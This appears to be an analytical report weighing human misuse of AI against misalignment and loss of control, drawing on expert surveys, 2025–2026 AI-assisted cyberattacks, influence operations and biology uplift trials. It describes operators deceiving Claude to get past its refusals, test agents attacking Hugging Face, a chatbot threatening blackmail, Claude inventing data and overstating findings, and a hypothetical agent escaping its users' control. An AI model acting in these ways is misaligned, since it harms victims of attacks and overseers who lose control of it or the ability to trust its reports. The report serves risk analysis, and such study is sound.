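# Human misuse, advanced AI and the timing of superintelligence governance

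## Three claims about where AI danger comes from and when to act

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, prove theorems and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and informed people disagree sharply about how dangerous they are. Some warn that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, signed by senior scientists in the field, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More warnings followed in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that neither it nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction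 within a decade above 10%.

Critics of these warnings usually make three claims. The first is that people who misuse AI, or who build and use it carelessly, are the greater danger in the near term, roughly the next five years. The second is that the physical world limits AI, since a program cannot eliminate the people who supply its power, chips and repairs. The third is that rules for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, can wait until it is closer. Critics often treat the three as a single position, but they are separable, and some of the best-known critics accept one while rejecting another.

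### Who makes the claims, and who rejects them

One version of the claim about people concerns malice, and another concerns carelessness. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, written for the technology site VentureBeat, Franzen (2026) reviewed the September warnings and answered that there was "a much higher risk of AI being misused" by other humans. Franzen expects that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it did not, people would have comparably powerful AIs on their side.

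The computer scientist Cal Newport attributes the danger to carelessness. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, also from September 2026, he denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence and predicts "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His main example is the July 2026 intrusion, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. (An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human direction.) He compares the test to sending experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one of them avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge. He wants governments to intervene against the companies now.

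The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a related distinction in March 2023. *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* separates the risk from superintelligent machines beyond human control from the risk from "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable but which millions of people use and connect to other software. On this view, how much access a system has matters most, since even a foolish person with the nuclear codes could cause a catastrophe. Marcus refused to rank the two risks, pointing out that nobody stops working on sepsis because cancer kills more people. He also thought it reasonable to worry already about machines that might escape control later, so his argument gives little support to delaying action on superintelligence.

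The economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu makes the most developed argument. In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, an opinion article reprinted by the Oman Observer (2024), Acemoglu (2024) wrote that even on a path to superintelligence "the most immediate danger" would come from people who misuse AI that falls short of it. He supposes that superintelligence is first built in, say, 2040, and that no AI acts on its own before then. One year earlier, AI is already almost superintelligent, and a firm, government or consortium, which he calls Corporation X, controls it. Corporation X could destroy democracy if it wanted to. It could also damage democracy unintentionally, for instance by enriching its shareholders until inequality passes some threshold. Guardrails in the AI would not help, because Corporation X can use its own technology however it likes, and competition might only make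 it and its rival more ruthless. Acemoglu concludes that the threat people attribute to superintelligence would arrive before superintelligence itself, and that the remedy is stronger institutions to restrain companies and governments.

This is a good argument that perfectly obedient AI would not make people safe. It is weaker as a ranking of dangers, because it leaves open how bad things get after T. It also depends heavily on the assumption that AI does not act on its own before T. Acemoglu adds that if AI becomes "self-acting" earlier, that earlier day counts as T. Newport, who does not believe in superintelligence, reports that millions of software developers use AI agents every day. If these agents count as self-acting, T has already arrived without superintelligence, and a description of the year before T no longer applies to the present.

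Acemoglu has since changed his view of AI's capabilities. In 2024 he thought it "highly unlikely" that the field was on the path to superintelligence. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he praised AI's mathematical proofs and said that only people with their heads in the sand still think the models are parrots. He remained very worried about what happens if nobody redirects AI now, and his view of who the danger comes from did not depend on AI staying weak.

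Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues state the claim about the physical world most clearly in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They noted that people supply AI with energy, raw materials, chips and networks, and that "Without human inputs, AI systems are incapable of maintaining themselves." Before a superintelligence could dispose of humanity and still maintain itself, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centre construction and the logistics between them. The researchers argued that robotics advances more slowly than software because nobody can copy a machine instantly. Each step towards full automation would also give people a chance to intervene. The argument concerns extinction by AI acting alone. It does not lessen the danger of misuse, because a person who misuses AI can already act in the physical world, and the researchers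 accept in the same article that flawed AI in weapons systems could kill millions.

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), an article from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, makes a moderate case for waiting. It advises policymakers and researchers to spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent risks, and adds that protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence. Many specialists agree with at least the first point. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 42% agreed that human-level AI "is too far away to be worth worrying about". But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements.

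The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, rejects the whole approach. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It sees no reason for AI to stop at human ability, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Franzen disagrees with the second of these claims. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately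 surprised if it were still two decades off. It therefore wants a rapid and aggressive policy response.

Much of what MIRI and Acemoglu claim is compatible. MIRI can grant everything Acemoglu says about the year before T, and Acemoglu can grant that a misaligned superintelligence would be a disaster. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten replying to an earlier Acemoglu article, the blogger Scott Alexander complained of an inference from "AI is dangerous now" to "AI cannot be dangerous later". Nobody defends that inference when it is spelled out, but calling misuse "the real danger" makes it easy to draw without noticing.

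### What the words mean

Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system. Human error and neglect cause unintended harm when people build, deploy or trust AI carelessly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk* gives examples of this in organisations, such as a company that accidentally leaks an AI system or fails to invest in safety research.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot readily stop the systems. Misalignment can occur without loss of control. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an early version of a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. Nobody had intended this message, but the developers could still switch the chatbot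 off.

The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control more strictly. It requires that AI operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude an episode that engineers end within days. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, which seems more useful for judging real incidents.

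Superintelligence has no agreed definition. Acemoglu defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, while MIRI requires that it substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. A system could meet Acemoglu's definition years before it met MIRI's.

One event can fall under several of these headings at once. Suppose a criminal gang steals an AI agent from a company that guarded it badly, and orders it to rob one bank. The gang wants to avoid attention, but the agent finds that it can get more money by spreading to forty other banks, and does so. The gang tries to call it off and fails. In this case, the gang misused AI, the company was negligent, the agent was misaligned with its users, and its users lost control of it.

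*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the risk categories in this literature "fairly subjective". The dangers also interact. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that techniques for controlling an AI's behaviour in fine detail may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since whoever controls the AI can use them.

### Three senses of "greater danger"

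One danger can be greater than another because it causes harm more often. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found that malicious use made up over 22% of the harms in a database of AI incidents, compared with 17% of the risks that researchers describe and only 4% of those that developers list for their own models. This supports the critics' complaint that specialists overlook misuse. However, the 22% is a share of recorded incidents and doesn't account for severity, so a fake video counts as much as a hospital shutdown.

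A danger can also be greater in the sense that people can be more certain it is real. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that misuse and crime already show up in actual incidents. The evidence for catastrophic and existential risks comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgment.

The remaining sense is expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its size. This can reverse the ranking. Suppose, using invented numbers, criminals who use AI have a 90% chance each year of causing 100 units of harm, and a loss-of-control disaster has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a million units. The expected harm is then 90 units a year from the criminals and 1,000 from loss of control.

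- Crime: 0.9 × 100 = 90 units a year.
- Disaster: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units a year.

Crime is more frequent and more certain, but the expected harm from the disaster is about eleven times as large. Crime would have the larger expected harm if the yearly chance of disaster were below 0.009% (90 ÷ 1,000,000). Five years without a disaster would not show whether the chance is above or below that threshold, because the probability of such a period is 99.5% at a yearly chance of 0.1% and 99.96% at 0.009%.

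Richards and colleagues object that this kind of reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes preventing it the top priority. This is a fair objection to arguments that assume infinite stakes. With finite stakes, the probability of extinction still matters, but nobody can measure it.

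### What experts estimate

The best recent attempt to have experts rate the two dangers separately is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe in the next five years, rating only the risks within their expertise. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They gave one estimate assuming no additional measures against AI risks and another assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

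| Risk | Experts in that field | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks (misuse) | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones (misalignment) | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities (either route) | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |

The figure for misuse is higher than the one for misalignment, as the critics would predict, but only by about four percentage points. The confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the figure for misalignment. The comparison is also imperfect, because misalignment is a possible cause of losing control rather than the same thing, and the dangerous capabilities category mixes deliberate and unintended harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and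 dangerous capabilities.

There is some reason to doubt these numbers. The panelists were specialists in AI risk with no forecasting record, some of whom nominated themselves, and people who choose to study a danger may rate it highly. The top category of the scale also has no upper limit, so a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and human extinction each count as one catastrophe. The study therefore cannot rank the two dangers by expected harm, which is the ranking MIRI cares about most.

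Estimates are much lower when the threshold is stricter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and a 1% chance if it is rapid. The median expert gave a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, a 62% chance by 2050. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as likely causes, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. This ranking supports Newport's version of the claim about people more than Franzen's.

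Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, while the audience at a Harvard event gave about 50% on a nearly identical question. Careful discussion does not necessarily close such gaps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), which brought together 22 people who disagreed, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, a gap of more than 160 times. In the invented example above, an elevenfold change was enough to reverse the ranking. Such estimates can show which dangers informed people take seriously, and that few specialists treat misalignment as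 negligible beside misuse, but not how often either catastrophe would occur.

### Where the claims meet the evidence

This report tests the claims against nine cases. Four bear on the claim that people are the greater near-term danger: cyberattacks by people using AI, trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology, armed forces' reliance on AI in targeting and crises, and the July 2026 intrusion, where neglect and loss of control are hardest to tell apart. Humanoid robots and AI 2027, a published scenario of an AI takeover, test the claim that the physical world limits AI. The biology trials also bear on that claim, because laboratory work takes skilled hands. The last three cases concern whether rules for superintelligence can wait: the White House's 2016 decision to leave the matter for later, the proposed treaty to ban superintelligence and the rival case for resilience (society's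 capacity to absorb harm and recover from it), and the 2026 proposals to pace the most advanced AI.

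## Cyberattacks by people using AI, 2025 and 2026

Cyberattacks are a natural first test of the claim that people who misuse AI are the greater near-term danger. An attacker needs no laboratory or factory, so physical limits do little to protect the victims. People who wanted to do harm were behind the campaigns of 2025 and autumn 2026, whereas nobody ordered the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

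### An espionage campaign with AI doing most of the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its model Claude to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected.

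Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of getting into a system and searching it. People chose the targets and gave permission at a few points: before Claude broke in, before it used stolen passwords to go further, and before data left the victim's network. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. If the longer reviews went with the longer runs, people supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time.

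The human operators did a small share of the work but had nearly all of the control. The campaign was therefore a clear case of misuse. Anthropic trains the model to refuse such work, so the operators had to deceive it by posing as employees of legitimate security firms.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions into major technology companies and government agencies. The attackers took account details and internal data, and apparently handed continuing access to other teams. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate the value of what was stolen. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

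Anthropic concluded that less experienced and poorer groups could now potentially mount attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because GTG-1002 was well funded and professional, and had built its own software to coordinate many copies of Claude. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that technical skill no longer separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, but "orchestration" did, meaning roughly the ability to make AI agents and tools work together. By the summer of 2026, anyone could download the kind of orchestration software that GTG-1002 had to build for itself.

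### The rise of autumn 2026

The best-known download was Artex, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The security news site ThreatRoundup reported in *FBI* (2026) that Artex appeared in July 2026 and that attackers were abusing it within weeks. Its removal from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October seems to have achieved little. Of the 8,427 Artex control panels counted on the internet between June and late November, 90% first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

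On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about such programs, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC named Artex as the predominant tool. Attackers had reportedly used Artex to compromise the European Commission in October. Faisal (2026) noted in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks the NCSC described caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold from which people or AI agents could continue.

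Three weeks earlier, British officials had sounded less certain. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses rather than newly found ones, as the NCSC described in its November warning.

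The FBI followed with a warning on 5 December. It dated the campaigns to "at least October 2026" and said they had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI described the trend as a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), but ThreatRoundup adds that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, as they did in 2025. The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents.

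The best numbers come from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission. Its summary of recent data breaches, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), counts the reports of unauthorised access that the commission received from businesses each month.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | More than 1 million people affected | Number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
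| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

Businesses reported about five times as many incidents per day in October as in September. They reported 1,256 incidents in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and two thirds as many in the first 16 days of October.

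Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. However, the commission's figures cover all unauthorised access and do not show how many of the 830 reports involved AI. Reports had already been climbing since May, but October's jump looks too sudden to be part of that trend. It also fits the timing that the British and American agencies give, so AI is a plausible main cause.

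### Why incident counts are a poor measure of harm

Even as a count of break-ins, 830 is rough. The commission notes that a business and the contractor handling its data may both report the same event. If one contractor kept customer records for 50 shops, a single break-in could produce 51 reports. The figure also misses some break-ins because it leaves out public bodies, as well as banks, telecoms companies and others that report through different ministries. The commission files each report under the month it arrived, so some of the break-ins counted in October may have happened earlier.

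Incident counts also hide how much incidents differ. Six of the 2,094 reports since April (0.3%) involved more than 10 million people each, so together they account for at least 60 million of the roughly 260 million people affected, a total that counts many people more than once. The severity of a breach also doesn't depend only on how many people it affects. The theft of a shop's mailing list may affect millions and do little damage, while GTG-1002's handful of intrusions would barely change the totals in a table like Japan's, even if every victim noticed and reported them.

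The number of reported attacks depends partly on how easy they are to detect. The NCSC found that the automated attack tools of 2026 are noisy, so reports could be rising partly because attackers are easier to catch, as well as because there are more of them. The agency warns that future tools may prioritize stealth, in which case reports could fall while the harm grows. AI companies see even less, because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and no AI company has records of what people do with open models on their own computers.

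None of the British, Japanese or American accounts gives a figure for money lost, which limits their support for the claim about people. They support it if "greater danger" means harm that is more frequent or more certain. They are much weaker evidence about expected harm, because the agencies describe nothing close to the catastrophes in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. A fivefold rise in data breaches might mean that a very large attack has become more likely, or only that small attacks have become easier to carry out.

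### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the AI tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. But it said the automated tools are quicker than people working without them, search exhaustively, adjust at once when something fails and cost little to run at scale. The security company Sophos, in *AI Security 2026* (2026), similarly concluded from a customer base of more than 625,000 organisations that AI speeds up familiar operations and that the evidence for entirely new types of attack is "limited rather than absent".

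This is partly reassuring, because known precautions work against known attacks. The NCSC says that good practice can prevent nearly every attack it has seen. But if attacks become cheaper, they can create new victims even when the methods are old. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a criminal has a 2% chance of breaking into a small firm and would make $10,000 by succeeding.

- Expected takings: 0.02 × $10,000 = $200 per attempt.
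- With a skilled person's day of work at $400: a loss of $200 per attempt.
- With an AI agent at $20: a gain of $180 per attempt.

The firm's defences and the attack are the same in both cases. The firm was safe only because attacking it wasn't worth a day of anyone's time, and the same is true of every similar firm. I therefore expect "faster and cheaper" attacks to matter most for small organisations that never used to attract skilled attackers.

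Easier attacks also make neglect more dangerous. The NCSC warns that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. If good practice would stop nearly all of these attacks, carelessness by the victims contributed to nearly all of them. Franzen's worry about malice and Newport's about carelessness therefore apply to the same break-ins.

The finding may not stay true for long. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, one in which the designers had planted no flaw. The December warning was about what the best models can do. The attackers described in the November warning were largely using "cheap, capable open models" or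 illegally resold access. Once cheap models can do the same as the best ones, attackers may no longer need to rely on old weaknesses.

### The PHP flaws: who gains more from AI?

In October 2026 defenders and attackers raced each other over two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws while auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models. Together the flaws, which were soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take control of a server without logging in.

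The researchers had planned a coordinated announcement, but details leaked first, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*. Security firms saw the first attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before PHP released its fixes, and "mass activity" began soon after the release, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. The flaws therefore do not explain Japan's figures, which stop on 16 October. Many operators took their websites offline as a precaution, which does not show that anyone had hacked the sites, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell*. The shutdowns still caused harm that no count of breaches includes.

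Heavy activity need not mean many successful attacks. Alspach noted on the day of the fixes that WatchTowr, one of the firms that observed the attempts, had not identified the attackers or established how many organisations they had compromised.

OpenAI believes frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. This matters a great deal because the underlying bug was about ten years old, and if criminals with AI had found it first, no fix would have been on the way. It is hard to be sure that no attacker found the flaws earlier, though, since a spy agency that had used them sparingly might have left little trace. There is also a selection effect, because the public hears about flaws that defenders find but may never hear about those that attackers find and keep secret.

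Wiz, a Google-owned security firm that helped disclose the flaws, said that frontier models had made it substantially easier to turn the old bug into a working attack (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*). After the leak, attackers could get that help too. AI also helped defenders test the fixes, but people still had to install them on an enormous number of servers, many of which run outdated versions of PHP.

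That asymmetry goes beyond PHP. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders who let an AI agent change live systems may break them, a risk that matters little to someone attacking another person's system. Defenders may do better in the longer term. Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026, and attackers cannot use those flaws against anyone who has installed the updates. On PHP, defenders released fixes four days after the first known attempts, so they are probably ahead, but by less than OpenAI's account suggests.

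### Influence campaigns

AI has helped people who want to change minds less than it has helped hackers. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles, counting republications, in about a dozen outlets. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

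The Russian campaign went further. Its operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local employees apparently had no idea whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. A few of these fabrications spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them, Antoniuk reports. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and much of what the organisation published was original research by its local employees.

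OpenAI said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier. Its investigator Ben Nimmo had made a similar point to KQED in 2024, saying that AI helps propagandists produce more text and translate it better, but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting it in front of people in a credible way. This may be why AI has helped hackers more. A hacker who tries ten thousand systems needs only one of them to be open, but posting ten thousand comments doesn't help a propagandist if nobody reads them.

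## Trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

Using AI to make biological weapons is the form of misuse that could kill the most people, because an infectious agent can spread far beyond where it is released. Counting incidents, as Japan's regulator does with data breaches, doesn't help much because attacks are very rare and a single one could be catastrophic. But researchers can test part of the danger with experiments that measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with AI than with the other tools they have, such as web search.

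### How an uplift trial works

In these trials, researchers recruit people about as skilled as the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use an AI model, often a version without safeguards so that refusals don't hide its capabilities. Both groups attempt the same task, and experts score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. The internet-only group shows what people can do without AI, so that a chatbot isn't credited for repeating what anyone could find on Wikipedia. Without random assignment, the most capable volunteers might all choose AI.

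Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitute tasks. In some trials, volunteers write a plan, which can cover a whole attack but tests only knowledge. In others, they do laboratory work on a harmless organism, which tests practical skill but covers only some of the steps.

Such trials were uncommon until recently. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven leading AI companies, Anthropic.

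### Results on paper

Early studies found little evidence that AI helped participants. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. The participants used public models, which often refused to help. OpenAI's 2024 study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students avoided that problem by using a research version of GPT-4. With the model, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but chance could easily explain both gains.

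Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

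In April 2026 Anthropic reported a harder test, in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

| Help available | Participants or runs | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
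| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But one critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, so a protocol with four fails as surely as one with seven, and even the best had two. An experienced virologist might find and repair the remaining errors, but a novice probably wouldn't know where to look. The numbers are also noisy. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than an earlier group did with the older Opus 4.5, which may reflect luck or the extra day the earlier group had to complete the work.

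In June 2026, Anthropic moved on to testing teams, using its model Claude Mythos 5. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled AI user, drafted plans for catastrophic scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but all five plans had critical gaps.

The company was more worried by a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

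Anthropic treated this as its strongest evidence that the model could replace scarce expertise. The evidence is still thin. Every team had the model, so there was no control group, and even if all six teams had been equally good, there was a one in five chance that at least two generalist teams would beat every specialist team. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Claude Mythos 5.1, in results published in September, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Together, the two rounds suggest that AI closed most of the gap between generalists and specialists on this task, at least on paper.

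These 2026 trials relied on trained biologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) instead tested novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds took on longer computer tasks. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The AI models alone did better than the novices using AI.

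### Results at the bench

None of this shows that a novice could do the work by hand. The research group Epoch AI said that AI companies' tests arguably miss the physical obstacles sceptics care about most, and that laboratory trials with people are probably the only way to answer those sceptics. Two early pilots were too small to do so. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and basic protocols, and saw no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The other, with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also found no significant difference.

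Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a type common in gene therapy. Staff gave everyone safety training and four hours of training in using AI, but did not teach them biology.

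The researchers assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. The main question, registered in advance, was how many people in each group would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about 2.6.

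The partial results look better for AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers divided the tasks into. A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered comparison. Still, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* seems right to describe the overall pattern as a positive trend that falls short of statistical significance.

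Novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer tasks as novices without it but, on the best estimate, only 1.4 times as likely to succeed at the bench. One of the models in the bench trial, OpenAI's o3, had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The comparison between results on paper and at the bench is rough, since answering a question correctly is a different achievement from completing weeks of work.

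### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample sterile or tell when cells look unhealthy. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Over the weeks, AI users came to think less of the AI's help, while people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

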